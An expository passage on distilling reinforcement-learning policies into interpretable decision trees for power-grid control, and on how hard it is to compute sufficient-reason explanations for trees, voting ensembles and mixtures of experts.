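They think noisy labels are the likely explanation. For each state in the training data, they drew three actions at random from the teacher's probabilities instead of recording its preferred action. If the teacher gives one action a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the less likely action wins a majority of the three draws 35 per cent of the time. A student with thousands of leaves can fit this noise, while a small tree has to group many similar states together, so the noise tends to average out.

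The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require training both students on the teacher's preferred actions. With those clean labels, the forest might be the better copy. The two students also had almost identical returns, despite their difference in fidelity. Still, the result shows that an engineer should measure fidelity instead of assuming that it rises with size.

The single tree is also easy to summarise, because one of its leaves covers 89.6 per cent of the samples and always chooses the same action. However, it doesn't show how the teacher makes decisions. The researchers measured how much each policy depends on its inputs and found that the teacher relied mainly on how heavily loaded the power lines were, while the tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected. The tree was also not always cautious, and in one episode it briefly loaded a line to more than 120 per cent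 of its limit.

### Explanations computed by machine

If a policy is too large to read, an engineer can still compute explanations of individual decisions. One useful explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of variables whose current values guarantee the action whatever values the other variables take. In CartPole, for example, the pole's angle and angular velocity might guarantee a push to the right.

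*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard such explanations are to compute. Checking a sufficient reason for a single tree is fast. The computer follows every path that agrees with the fixed values and confirms that all the leaves it reaches hold the same action. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a single tree, so no efficient algorithm is known.

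In an ensemble whose trees vote, even checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, because the check may have to consider combinations of leaves from different trees. It remains hard with small trees if their number can grow. With a fixed number of trees, the check takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the number of trees. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. With voting linear models, the check can be hard even when there are only two.

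A hard mixture uses one expert per state rather than a vote, so the computer doesn't have to combine leaves from different experts. If the state variables are continuous, it can use linear programming to check whether any state with the fixed values reaches a leaf with a different action. Eight experts with four leaves each need at most 32 checks. This method doesn't work if the variables are binary, because even a gate over three constant experts can then encode the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. It also doesn't work for a soft mixture, where the action depends on all the experts.
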